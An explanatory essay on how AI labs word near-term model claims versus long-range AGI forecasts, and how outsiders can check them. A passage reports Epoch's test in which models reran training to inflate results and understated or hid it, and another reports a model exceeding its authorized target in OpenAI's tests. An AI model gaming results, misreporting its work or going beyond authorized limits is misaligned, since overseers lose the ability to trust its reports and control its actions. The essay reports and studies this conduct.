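# Why AI labs speak differently about their next models and about transformative AI

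## Two kinds of statement about future AI

The companies that train the most capable general AI models often make public statements about what AI will be able to do. Some of these statements are about a model that is about to be released or has just been released, and they tend to include test scores, prices and release dates. Others are about AI far more capable than anything now in use, which the companies usually say is some years away. These tend to give a rough span of years and few numbers. People outside the companies have to decide how far to believe each kind, often with little evidence beyond the statements themselves.

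A "lab" is a company that trains such models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and xAI, founded by Elon Musk, which makes Grok. A release claim is a lab's statement about what its newest or next model can do, or when it will come out. A long-range claim is a statement about AI far more capable than today's.

Many long-range claims depend on the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people at most mental work. Labs define it differently, and some of their leaders have grown frustrated with it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the term "hugely overloaded" in a livestream in October 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, and means AI that changes the economy or science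 on the scale of the industrial revolution. It could therefore arrive some time before or after AGI.

Claims about model releases rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. A model that scores 98% on a benchmark has done nearly all of the tasks, but that score may or may not be a good guide to how well it would do a customer's work.

### How a model reaches the public

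A model goes through several stages before anyone outside the lab can use it. In pre-training, engineers adjust a neural network until it is good at predicting an enormous amount of text and other data. In post-training, they shape how the model behaves. According to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company aligns the model to human preferences at this stage and then "red-teams" it, meaning testers try to make it misbehave.

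Next, the lab's own staff use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release. An early model can differ considerably from the product that customers eventually get. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* warns that models in development may not have finished their safety training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, from July 2026, reports that a model for long-running tasks failed during internal use in ways that existing tests did not catch. OpenAI paused staff access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored access on a limited basis.

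People inside the company decide whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends the safeguards a model needs, top management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

A lab can know about a model's capabilities weeks before its customers can test them, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on September 3, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), preliminary evidence emerged on August 7 that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities, and the company restricted the model to more secure research environments. On August 18, OpenAI told the public in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that an upcoming model might reach that level. By September 1, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model, given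 the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

When a lab talks about its next model, that model often already exists and staff have spent weeks testing it, so the lab's claims are closer to a report than to a forecast. Long-range claims are about systems that nobody has built.

### Who is listening

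Customers are the obvious audience for a release claim. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, set the company's own scores beside praise from firms that tried the model early, including the legal software company Harvey and the trading firm Jane Street. A week later, OpenAI pitched the model to businesses on a second page, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, as the model for "all the work businesses need to get done".

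Investors listen to both kinds of claim. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, observed that long-range predictions of AGI help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars now going into computing hardware and the energy to run it. Recruits listen too. OpenAI's December 2025 listing for a head of preparedness described a senior job anticipating harms that might emerge as models become more capable (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A candidate could infer from it what the company expected of its future models.

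Labs are addressing officials more directly. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) urged governments to act fast on cybersecurity, arguing that AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. A lab may also be speaking to investors when it addresses officials. The American Bazaar (2026) reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law to replace them. The company had filed to go public earlier that month. Potential investors can read a statement to Congress about "catastrophic AI risks" as a statement about how powerful the company expects its products to become.

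The general public mostly hears these claims second-hand, and they can become exaggerated in the retelling. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI wrote that attendance had fallen at the office hours several teams held to help researchers with technical problems, and that one team had stopped holding them. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that several teams had stopped. Long-range claims face a different problem, because many people dismiss them as soon as they hear them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on AI futures at Cambridge, told Barfield that talk of super-AI sets off an "immune reaction" because it sounds like science fiction.

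### From this week to some year

Labs' statements about the future spread out along a range, according to how far off their subject lies.

Release claims concern the near term. On September 3, 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems.

Product plans look slightly further ahead, by days or months. On the same day, OpenAI promised Astra to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days" and said that a new way for the model to keep notes during long coding sessions would become the default "in the coming weeks". Customers could check the first plan almost at once, and by the following week OpenAI was listing the model as available in its work and coding products.

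A dated goal is a capability that a lab says it aims to build by a named date, usually one to several years away. On October 28, 2025, Altman said OpenAI aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that "we may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. A writer for The Information who covered the event called the pair of dates a "very specific prediction". A goal differs from a prediction because people sometimes set goals that they think they will probably miss, so a lab that misses one has not necessarily made a wrong forecast. Altman also offered the 2028 goal in place of a date for AGI. TechRadar reported that when he was asked when AGI would happen, he said OpenAI would rather build an automated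 researcher and define what that means than satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

Long-range claims are at the far end. In a March 2025 submission, Anthropic (2025) told the White House's science policy office that "powerful AI" "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic uses this term for a system that matches or beats Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can use every computer interface that a person doing digital work can use, reasons on its own for days or weeks, and controls laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. On its website, Anthropic made the forecast more firmly, saying it expected that such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". If no such system exists by the summer of 2027, the website's forecast will have been wrong, but the one in the submission will be very hard to fault, because "could" and "as soon as" leave room for any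 later date.

### One lab, three days apart

OpenAI spoke in both ways in a single week of September 2026.

OpenAI's launch page for Astra, dated September 3, gives specific figures for the model's performance and price. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI reported 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's price was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. OpenAI introduced Astra in the opening line as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but it also published rivals' scores, some of which readers can use to dispute that claim. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. On a composite index from the firm Artificial Analysis,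 Astra scored 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7.

On September 6 the company published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki reported a "strong expectation", "based on internal results", that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive the development of their successors. If development stays on its current path, he wrote, the systems of "the next few years" will probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones. The essay has no figures for those results. It also gives no year and no way to measure a jump, so people looking back from 2030 could disagree in good faith about whether the expectation had come true.

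The essay is still a substantive warning, and hardly a sales pitch. Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and argued that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring (roughly, getting AI to do the right thing and being able to tell when it does not) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A warning can be worth heeding even when nobody can check afterwards whether it was right. But readers must rely largely on Pachocki's judgment and on results the company has not released, whereas they can check much of the launch page for themselves.

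### When near claims are hard to check

Long-range claims are usually harder to check than claims about upcoming releases, but not always. The same week in September includes several exceptions.

Outsiders can fully check some of what OpenAI announced with Astra. The model helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, where the previous best bound was 240, and OpenAI posted the proof, so any number theorist can go through it. But the company also reported a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI devised and ran the test, so customers have only the company's figures to go on. The August statement that Astra might reach the critical cyber threshold was even harder to check from outside, because the model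 was still weeks from release and the public had no access to it.

The research intern goal is a more awkward case because its target date has arrived. On September 6 OpenAI declared the goal met "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that does clearly specified research jobs "under human direction", including some that would occupy a skilled researcher for several days. Its evidence was internal and consisted of records of how much its researchers use AI agents and the agents' task success rates as judged by another AI system. The company called its measurement efforts preliminary and disclosed that on tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successes had needed at least one human intervention. "Under human direction" allows for some intervention, but how much is a matter of judgment, which so far OpenAI has made itself.

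Statements about AGI used to be clearly long-range. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that at the Astra launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" and said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. People could use Astra within days, but more access will not settle whether it is AGI, because its users do not agree on what would count.

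A claim about the distant future can also be easy to check. If a lab forecast that someone would lower the prime-gap bound from 186 to below 100 by 2035, mathematicians could easily settle the claim when the time came. Long-range claims become near-term ones as time passes. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI was a long-range claim in March 2025, but the window it named has now opened, and people can begin to compare the forecast with existing systems.

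What must a statement about future AI contain before anyone can judge whether it came true? What have the labs said about their next models and about transformative AI, and how consistent have they been? Do they speak differently about the two because of money and publicity, or because an honest forecaster would do the same when looking further ahead? The answer affects how suspicious a reader should be. How accurate have the labs been so far, and how much weight should outsiders give to the next claim of either kind? When a lab is wrong or won't show its evidence, what can courts, regulators or outside reviewers do?

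## What makes a claim about future AI checkable

A forecast that someone will lower the prime-gap bound below 100 by 2035 has an event and a date, and the forecaster could add a probability, such as 30%. Settling it also requires a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true. The rule here might require a published proof that passes a computer proof checker. Someone also has to judge whether the rule was met, and that person needs access to the evidence. This is easy to arrange for prime gaps, since anyone can download a proof and run the checker on it.

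Forecasts about AI rarely have all six parts. A forecaster who gives no date can always say that the event is still coming. One who gives no probability can take credit if the event happens and say it was only a possibility if it doesn't. The criterion and the judge matter most when the event is loosely defined, such as the arrival of an AI as good as a research intern, because two honest people can disagree about whether the same system qualifies. Evidence is the main difficulty when the event would happen inside a company.

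Narrowing a claim can make it easier to check, but may also remove what made it interesting. In August 2026, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, observed that benchmarks of AI's research ability cover only narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. Anyone could settle a forecast about such a benchmark without learning whether AI can do research.

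### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of powerful AI had an event and a rough date but no probability. Readers have to infer one from the wording, and "will emerge" on Anthropic's website is much firmer than "could emerge as soon as" in its White House submission. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, compared the two in November 2025 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He noted that Anthropic's website credited the forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Amodei wrote only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and that "there are also ways it could take much longer".

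Anthropic also wrote, more firmly, in its White House submission that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt took that to mean a probability of perhaps 80% by then. He assumed Anthropic meant about 50% for early 2027, though he thought some of its wording would fit 25%.

Anthropic describes powerful AI at length but not precisely. In Amodei's essay, it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch, and its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI already does the first of these. Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that the company's models had helped to solve more than 100 mathematics problems that had been open for decades (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). It is unclear who would judge the novels.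 A forecast with this many parts can come true in some parts and not others, which would give both its defenders and its critics evidence to cite.

Greenblatt therefore replaced the description with three things that powerful AI ought to be able to do:

- carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, at a pace at least comparable to what people would manage;
- do virtually all the scientific research that people can do remotely, for any given company or laboratory, in most of the relevant fields;
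- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though not all of them at once, because there might not be enough computing power.

He set the deadline at the start of July 2027, a generous reading of "early 2027". If AI obviously could not do any of the three by then, he would call the forecast clearly false. He gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving in time.

Some outcomes would still be hard to judge. For example, an AI might be able to run a lab's research but not replace most accountants. Greenblatt considered the automation of AI research the minimum that Anthropic had predicted, so he would presumably judge the prediction wrong if AI could not do that, whatever else it could do.

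### Looking for powerful AI in December 2026

The forecast period has not ended, but the public evidence so far goes against at least one of Greenblatt's three points. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own everyday work, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch is only one employer, and a rather unusual one, but an AI that could do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs should have managed its tasks.

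However, Anthropic forecast only that powerful AI would exist, not that it would be on sale, and a lab could keep it to itself for a while. Greenblatt thought the automation of AI research should be relatively easy to judge, "at least" for people who work at AI companies; everyone else depends on what the companies let them see.

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks up to October 29, 2026, held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the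 acceleration. That is a large effect, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt's question, since research could go twice as fast and still need people at every stage.

Readers also cannot check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave the public with a conclusion based on evidence that METR has seen and is not allowed to share.

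Anthropic had also expressed more certainty in public than in private. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version of the report, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Both versions are consistent with a true figure of 1.9, but someone who read only the public one would have been more confident that the figure was below two.

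A company and a reviewer with good access can still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold the company has already set. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

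Amodei has meanwhile restated the forecast in looser terms. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or "considerably further out". In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* called it likely if AI's scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer". (Scaling laws are the regular improvements researchers have found in AI as they use more computing power.) A year or two from June 2026 is mid-2027 to mid-2028, so the new range begins about where Greenblatt's deadline falls. The forecast is also now conditional, so it would not be wrong if the scaling laws broke down before then.

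Amodei could also help make the original forecast fail, because a lab forecasting its own products, unlike a weather forecaster, can affect the outcome. He told CBS News in September 2026 that the exponential growth of AI was a "warning sign that we need to slow down". If the labs took his advice, powerful AI might come late for reasons that had little to do with how well Anthropic understood the technology.

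### Milestones on the way

Waiting until July 2027 to check the forecast is unsatisfying, especially if it is right and people have a few months to prepare. Greenblatt looked for earlier predictions from Anthropic that would show whether the forecast was on course, and found only one, about code. So he worked out what Anthropic should expect, starting from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI speeding up its own development. He estimated that in October 2025 real progress was about four months behind the scenario. Anthropic's forecast also put powerful AI roughly six months earlier than the scenario did. To fit the remaining steps into the time available, he had to compress them to about 60% of their original length.

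| Date | What should be true inside the lab if powerful AI is to arrive in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI makes research engineers about 1.3 times as fast |
| March 2026 | Engineers are 1.8 times as fast; AI completes most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Engineers are almost 3 times as fast; AI completes most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Engineers are about 5 times as fast; AI completes most tasks of many months |
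| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering without people |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research and development without people |

Greenblatt wrote the milestones, and Anthropic never agreed to them. He himself expected much slower progress. He thought December 2026 would look roughly like the March 2026 row, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast and AI typically completing tasks that take nearly a day. By now the two paths should be different enough to tell which one the labs are on.

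The available figures conflict. Patwardhan said in September, as Constantin reported, that OpenAI's models complete more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. That is less than the "most" in Greenblatt's March row and far from his September one, so it fits his slower path fairly well. METR's estimate for Anthropic fits it badly. Greenblatt had estimated that even engineers working ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster. If Anthropic's progress is about 90% faster than before, as in METR's central estimate, and AI accounts for four fifths of that gain, then AI alone has made progress roughly 70% faster. By Greenblatt's conversion, Anthropic's engineers would already be working far more than 1.75 times as fast. Alternatively, his conversion may be wrong, or METR's measure, which is based on benchmark scores, may capture something other than research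 progress.

Greenblatt suggested a more direct check using METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He guessed that a model's horizon on real work inside a lab was about half of what METR measured. But the measurements are very noisy. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI pointed out that this was because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to pin down the upper limit. Halving those figures gives a range from 2.5 hours, well short of a day's work, to 33 hours, about four working days, so the same measurement could put a lab behind the March milestone or well past it. The problem is probably getting worse. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are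 improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

### How much a miss would prove

If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, many people will say that Anthropic was wrong. Whether they are right depends on how likely Anthropic thought powerful AI was by that date, and it never gave a probability.

Suppose it meant 50%, as Greenblatt assumed. Even a forecaster with perfect judgment would miss half of such forecasts, so a miss is more useful for comparing rival forecasters. Anthropic would have given a 50% chance that powerful AI does not arrive, and Greenblatt gave 94%. If powerful AI does not arrive, that would favor Greenblatt by 94 to 50, or about 1.9 to 1. Someone who began by trusting both equally should then be only about 65% confident that Greenblatt had the better view.

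If powerful AI does arrive, that would be the more surprising outcome and much stronger evidence about whose view is right. Anthropic gave it a 50% chance and Greenblatt 6%, so its arrival would favor Anthropic's view by more than 8 to 1, and the same person should end up about 89% confident in that view.

If "will emerge" meant 90%, Anthropic would have given a miss only a 10% chance, and the ratio in Greenblatt's favor would be more than 9 to 1. The same miss could therefore count for little or for a great deal, depending on what "will emerge" meant, and Anthropic could choose the meaning afterwards. With "could emerge as soon as", Anthropic would hardly need to choose, because a miss is compatible with that wording.

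Greenblatt warned against concluding too much from a single miss. He still thought Anthropic should admit it and revise its views, and he would have had more sympathy for people who had made intermediate predictions and admitted which ones failed. That seems right, because one missed 50% forecast doesn't prove a forecaster wrong. It takes many forecasts to show whether someone's probabilities can be trusted, and there won't be many to count if forecasters can ignore the ones that failed.

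### Ninety percent of the code

Even a forecast with a number and a deadline can be hard to check. In the same month as the powerful AI forecast, Amodei said he thought that in three to six months, meaning between June and September 2025, the world would reach the point where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". People could not agree on whether this had come true, although it looks far easier to check than the powerful AI forecast. He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code, a claim that could hardly fail because of the "may".

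Greenblatt's understanding in November 2025 was that it had not, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. One complication is whose code Amodei meant. Ninety percent of the code at Anthropic is a much lower bar than 90% of code worldwide, because Anthropic's staff use AI more than most people do and have early access to the company's best models.

The share of code written by AI also depends on which lines count. Greenblatt guessed that AI was by then writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed to the company's shared codebase, and a larger share of single-use scripts. If an engineer writes 1,000 lines of a product by hand and has an AI write 9,000 lines of scripts to test it, AI has written 90% of the code but none of the product. Code that an AI drafts and a person then rewrites is even harder to attribute.

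Most people care most about how much more work gets done, and the share of lines of code written by AI is a poor guide to that. Greenblatt cited results in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic's employees reported that Claude was speeding them up by 20% to 40%. AI was probably writing most of their committed code at the time.

A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose that coding takes a share *c* of a researcher's time, that AI makes coding *s* times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

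1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*).

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time at all, the researcher would be only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, analyzed Anthropic's figures for the second quarter of 2026 and similarly argued that faster coding has a limited effect on output when code is useful only alongside other work. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and people can reorganize their work around faster coding, for instance by testing many more ideas. But results would grow in proportion to the number of tests only if the extra ideas were as good as the old ones.

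By mid-2026 Amodei's forecast looked better than it had the previous autumn. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May that the "vast majority" of people he met at frontier labs and around Silicon Valley now coded entirely through AI systems, and that they increasingly used AI to write the tests and check the code too (Clark 2026, *Automating AI Research*). In June, Amodei wrote that AI models were "writing most of the code at major AI companies". That is still a weaker claim than the one he had made for September 2025, because "most" could mean 60% and he had narrowed "the code" to code at the companies that use AI most heavily. He was probably right about the direction and too early about the date, at least for the labs. It is impossible to say how much too early without a measure that everyone accepts.

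He could have forecast that AI would write at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's main codebase during September 2025, and promised to publish the count. Outsiders could then have checked the forecast in October, though they would have had to trust Anthropic's count, and the forecast would have covered only one company.

### Forecasts, goals and promises

Some statements about the future are hard to check because it is unclear what kind of statement they are. "An automated AI researcher by March 2028" could be a forecast of what the speaker believes will happen, a goal they are trying to reach, or a promise to other people, who may rely on it.

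Forecasts, goals and promises should be judged differently when the date arrives and nothing has happened. A forecaster who gave the event a high probability should explain why it didn't happen. A company that missed a goal may still have been right to try, even if its chance of success was one in three. A company that broke a promise failed to do what it said, and it is more at fault if it privately thought success was unlikely, because it should have told the people who were relying on it.

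In its September 2026 announcement about the research intern, OpenAI also made something close to a promise. It wrote that whenever it finds that proceeding would pose "an unacceptable safety risk", it will respond appropriately, "including by slowing or stopping" development or deployment. Adding a probability would not make this easier to check, because outsiders would need to know what counts as unacceptable, and OpenAI decides that.

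In October 2025, OpenAI presented its two research dates as goals, but it used some of the language of forecasting. Altman warned that the company might fail to meet them. In remarks that Greenblatt quoted, Pachocki called the dates "internal goals" but said that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them", wording that suits a forecast better than a goal. Pachocki also said that OpenAI was planning for this progress, so the company evidently thought the dates realistic, but it did not say how likely it was to meet them.

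Eleven months later, Altman described the goal as a prediction. According to Constantin, he told 2,500 software developers on September 29, 2026 that OpenAI had predicted a year earlier that it would have an AI research intern within twelve months, and that it had reached the goal a few weeks before. If OpenAI had missed the date, Altman could have pointed to his warning that it might fail. OpenAI should get credit for reaching a difficult goal, if it did reach it, but less credit for foresight, since a miss would not have counted against it in the same way.

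### The research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's standard was little more than a job title. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Engadget described it at the time as an "intern-level" research assistant. By March 2026 the standard included a task length. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, described the September target as an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days. In September OpenAI kept that task length but specified that the tasks were well defined and the work was "under human direction".

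So the description changed from "autonomous" to "under human direction" in six months. It isn't clear that OpenAI made the goal easier, because "autonomous" may have been the magazine's word rather than the company's, and human interns also get well-defined tasks and a lot of direction. But OpenAI published the full definition in the same post in which it said it had met it. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and "published the grade".

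Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's researchers use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth were using more than $7,000. Across the research organization, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. As eWeek noted, that figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It counts the time agents spend on tasks they fail the same as the time they spend on tasks they complete.

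Other figures measure research more directly. Among OpenAI researchers who run experiments, the number of experiments per person reached a record in August, though the company noted that its computing power had also grown a great deal. OpenAI also sorted its agents' work into phases of AI research and found that high-level planning was still a "minimal fraction" of their output. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, counting only tasks where OpenAI's AI judge could determine what had happened.

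None of this shows how often the AI intern completes the work in its definition, which includes tasks of a few days. The only intervention rate in the text of OpenAI's announcement was for tasks of four to eight hours, and Patwardhan's figure of more than a third was for day-long tasks. The definition also doesn't include a success rate, so a system that completes a three-day task once in ten attempts "can" carry it out in one sense, though no research manager would want to depend on it.

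OpenAI could have used a better measure from Epoch AI's taxonomy of AI research tasks, which supplied the phases OpenAI used to sort its agents' work. The taxonomy lists more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Epoch suggested tracking the share of automated tasks over time. If OpenAI named the tasks its 2028 researcher must do and the rating it must reach on each, outsiders could at least argue about the ratings instead of the meaning of "researcher".

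### A test from outside

A month after OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI published the results of a test that had most of the parts of a checkable forecast. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked AI agents to invent a new post-training method. The comparison was a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had not seen that paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. To succeed, a model had to improve on the existing method by as much as the human researchers had.

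Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for that. Even this small gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models reported better results than their methods justified. When they could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model partway through training), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its reruns. Epoch could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. A person had to review everything the models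 submitted, which cancels some of the time an AI researcher is supposed to save. The inflated results also suggest that a lab counting its agents' successes should be careful about relying on the agents' own reports.

Newer models did better, but Epoch could no longer test whether they could invent the method, because they had probably seen the paper in training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method from memory, without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the same and gave up after several failed experiments. Even with the text of the original paper, Fable 5 fell short of the published result. The models apparently had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

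These results don't show that OpenAI was wrong about its intern. Nobody expects an intern to invent a training method alone, and OpenAI's definition allows a person to set the task and correct the work. Epoch's test, which used one problem in one branch of AI research, was closer to a test of the automated researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was still far from automating AI research, but they thought progress had been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

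Epoch plans to expand and repeat the test, which could give outsiders a figure to compare with OpenAI's own verdict in 2028. They will need one because OpenAI, in its September announcement, described the automated researcher as a system that can "work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, which would describe the intern nearly as well.

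## What labs say about the next release

Outsiders can usually check a lab's claims about its next model within months, whereas OpenAI's automated researcher is not due until 2028. Before a model's release, they can check little except dates. At launch, the lab publishes test scores and a system card, which reports the model's test results and risks. Over the following weeks, customers and independent testers can compare these with the model itself.

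### Before the launch

Some labs avoid missing release dates by not announcing any. In May 2025 Meta reportedly delayed Behemoth, its flagship model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. The Wall Street Journal put the new release at "fall or later", but Fortune (2025) pointed out that Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

Other labs hint at what their next release will be like. The night before OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*. *GPT-5 failed the hype test* (Field, 2025) described how this added to the excitement. A picture can greatly raise expectations without making a claim that could later be shown to be false.

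A lab may also warn people about an unreleased model. Before Astra came out, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The warning was sensible, but it would have been just as true if Astra had turned out to be harmless. On September 1 OpenAI officials made a firmer claim, reported by the journalist Seetharaman, that Astra was significantly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol in internal tests. Customers could start comparing the two models within days.

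### GPT-5 and the Ph.D.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, and many people expected its successor about a year later. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2024 that GPT-5 was late because the project was straining OpenAI's computing power. In February 2025, Altman lowered expectations for the next release, GPT-4.5, by presenting it as a stopgap, and raised expectations for GPT-5 by describing what it would improve. In April he postponed GPT-5 again, and OpenAI released the models o3 and o4-mini. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* recounts these delays, which ended when OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7.

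*ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?* (Smith, 2025) reported that Altman compared GPT-3, from 2020, to a high school student at the GPT-5 launch. He promised that GPT-5 would give even free users the equivalent of Ph.D.-level intelligence. Within days users were complaining that it struggled with basic tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). A model can answer doctoral exam questions and still make mistakes that no doctoral student would, and Altman had not said whether his promise ruled out such mistakes, so the complaints don't refute it. OpenAI also said that GPT-5 "feels more human", which is vaguer still. David Bader, a data scientist quoted in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), asked, "In which ways is it more human than it was before?"

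The reception of GPT-5 was mixed. The developer Simon Willison, who had early access, called it "my new favorite model", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025). Its benchmark scores were strong, though not always the best. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, GPT-5 scored 9.9% with its reasoning set to high, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 16%. OpenAI's presentation hurt the reception further. At least one bar chart in the livestream had a taller bar for a lower score, and within 48 hours Altman had acknowledged a "bumpy rollout", as City AM's *ChatGPT-5 launch took the shine off OpenAI* reported.

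Fortune (2025) reported that many critics blamed the "router", new software that chose which version of the model would answer each question. If they were right, OpenAI's scores and its customers' complaints could both have been accurate, because customers were not always using the version that had achieved those scores. Many customers were also upset about losing older models they had grown attached to. Removing those models was a real failure by OpenAI, but it has no bearing on whether GPT-5 was as capable as the company had claimed. A bad reception is therefore weaker evidence against a launch claim than it seems.

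### Waiting for Grok 5

Release dates are the easiest claims to check. In 2025, Elon Musk delayed xAI's Grok 5 to early 2026. According to Winsome Marketing's *Elon Musk Delays Grok 5 to 2026, Claims It Might Achieve AGI*, he also said the model would "outperform every frontier model out there" and gave it a 10% chance of reaching human-level intelligence.

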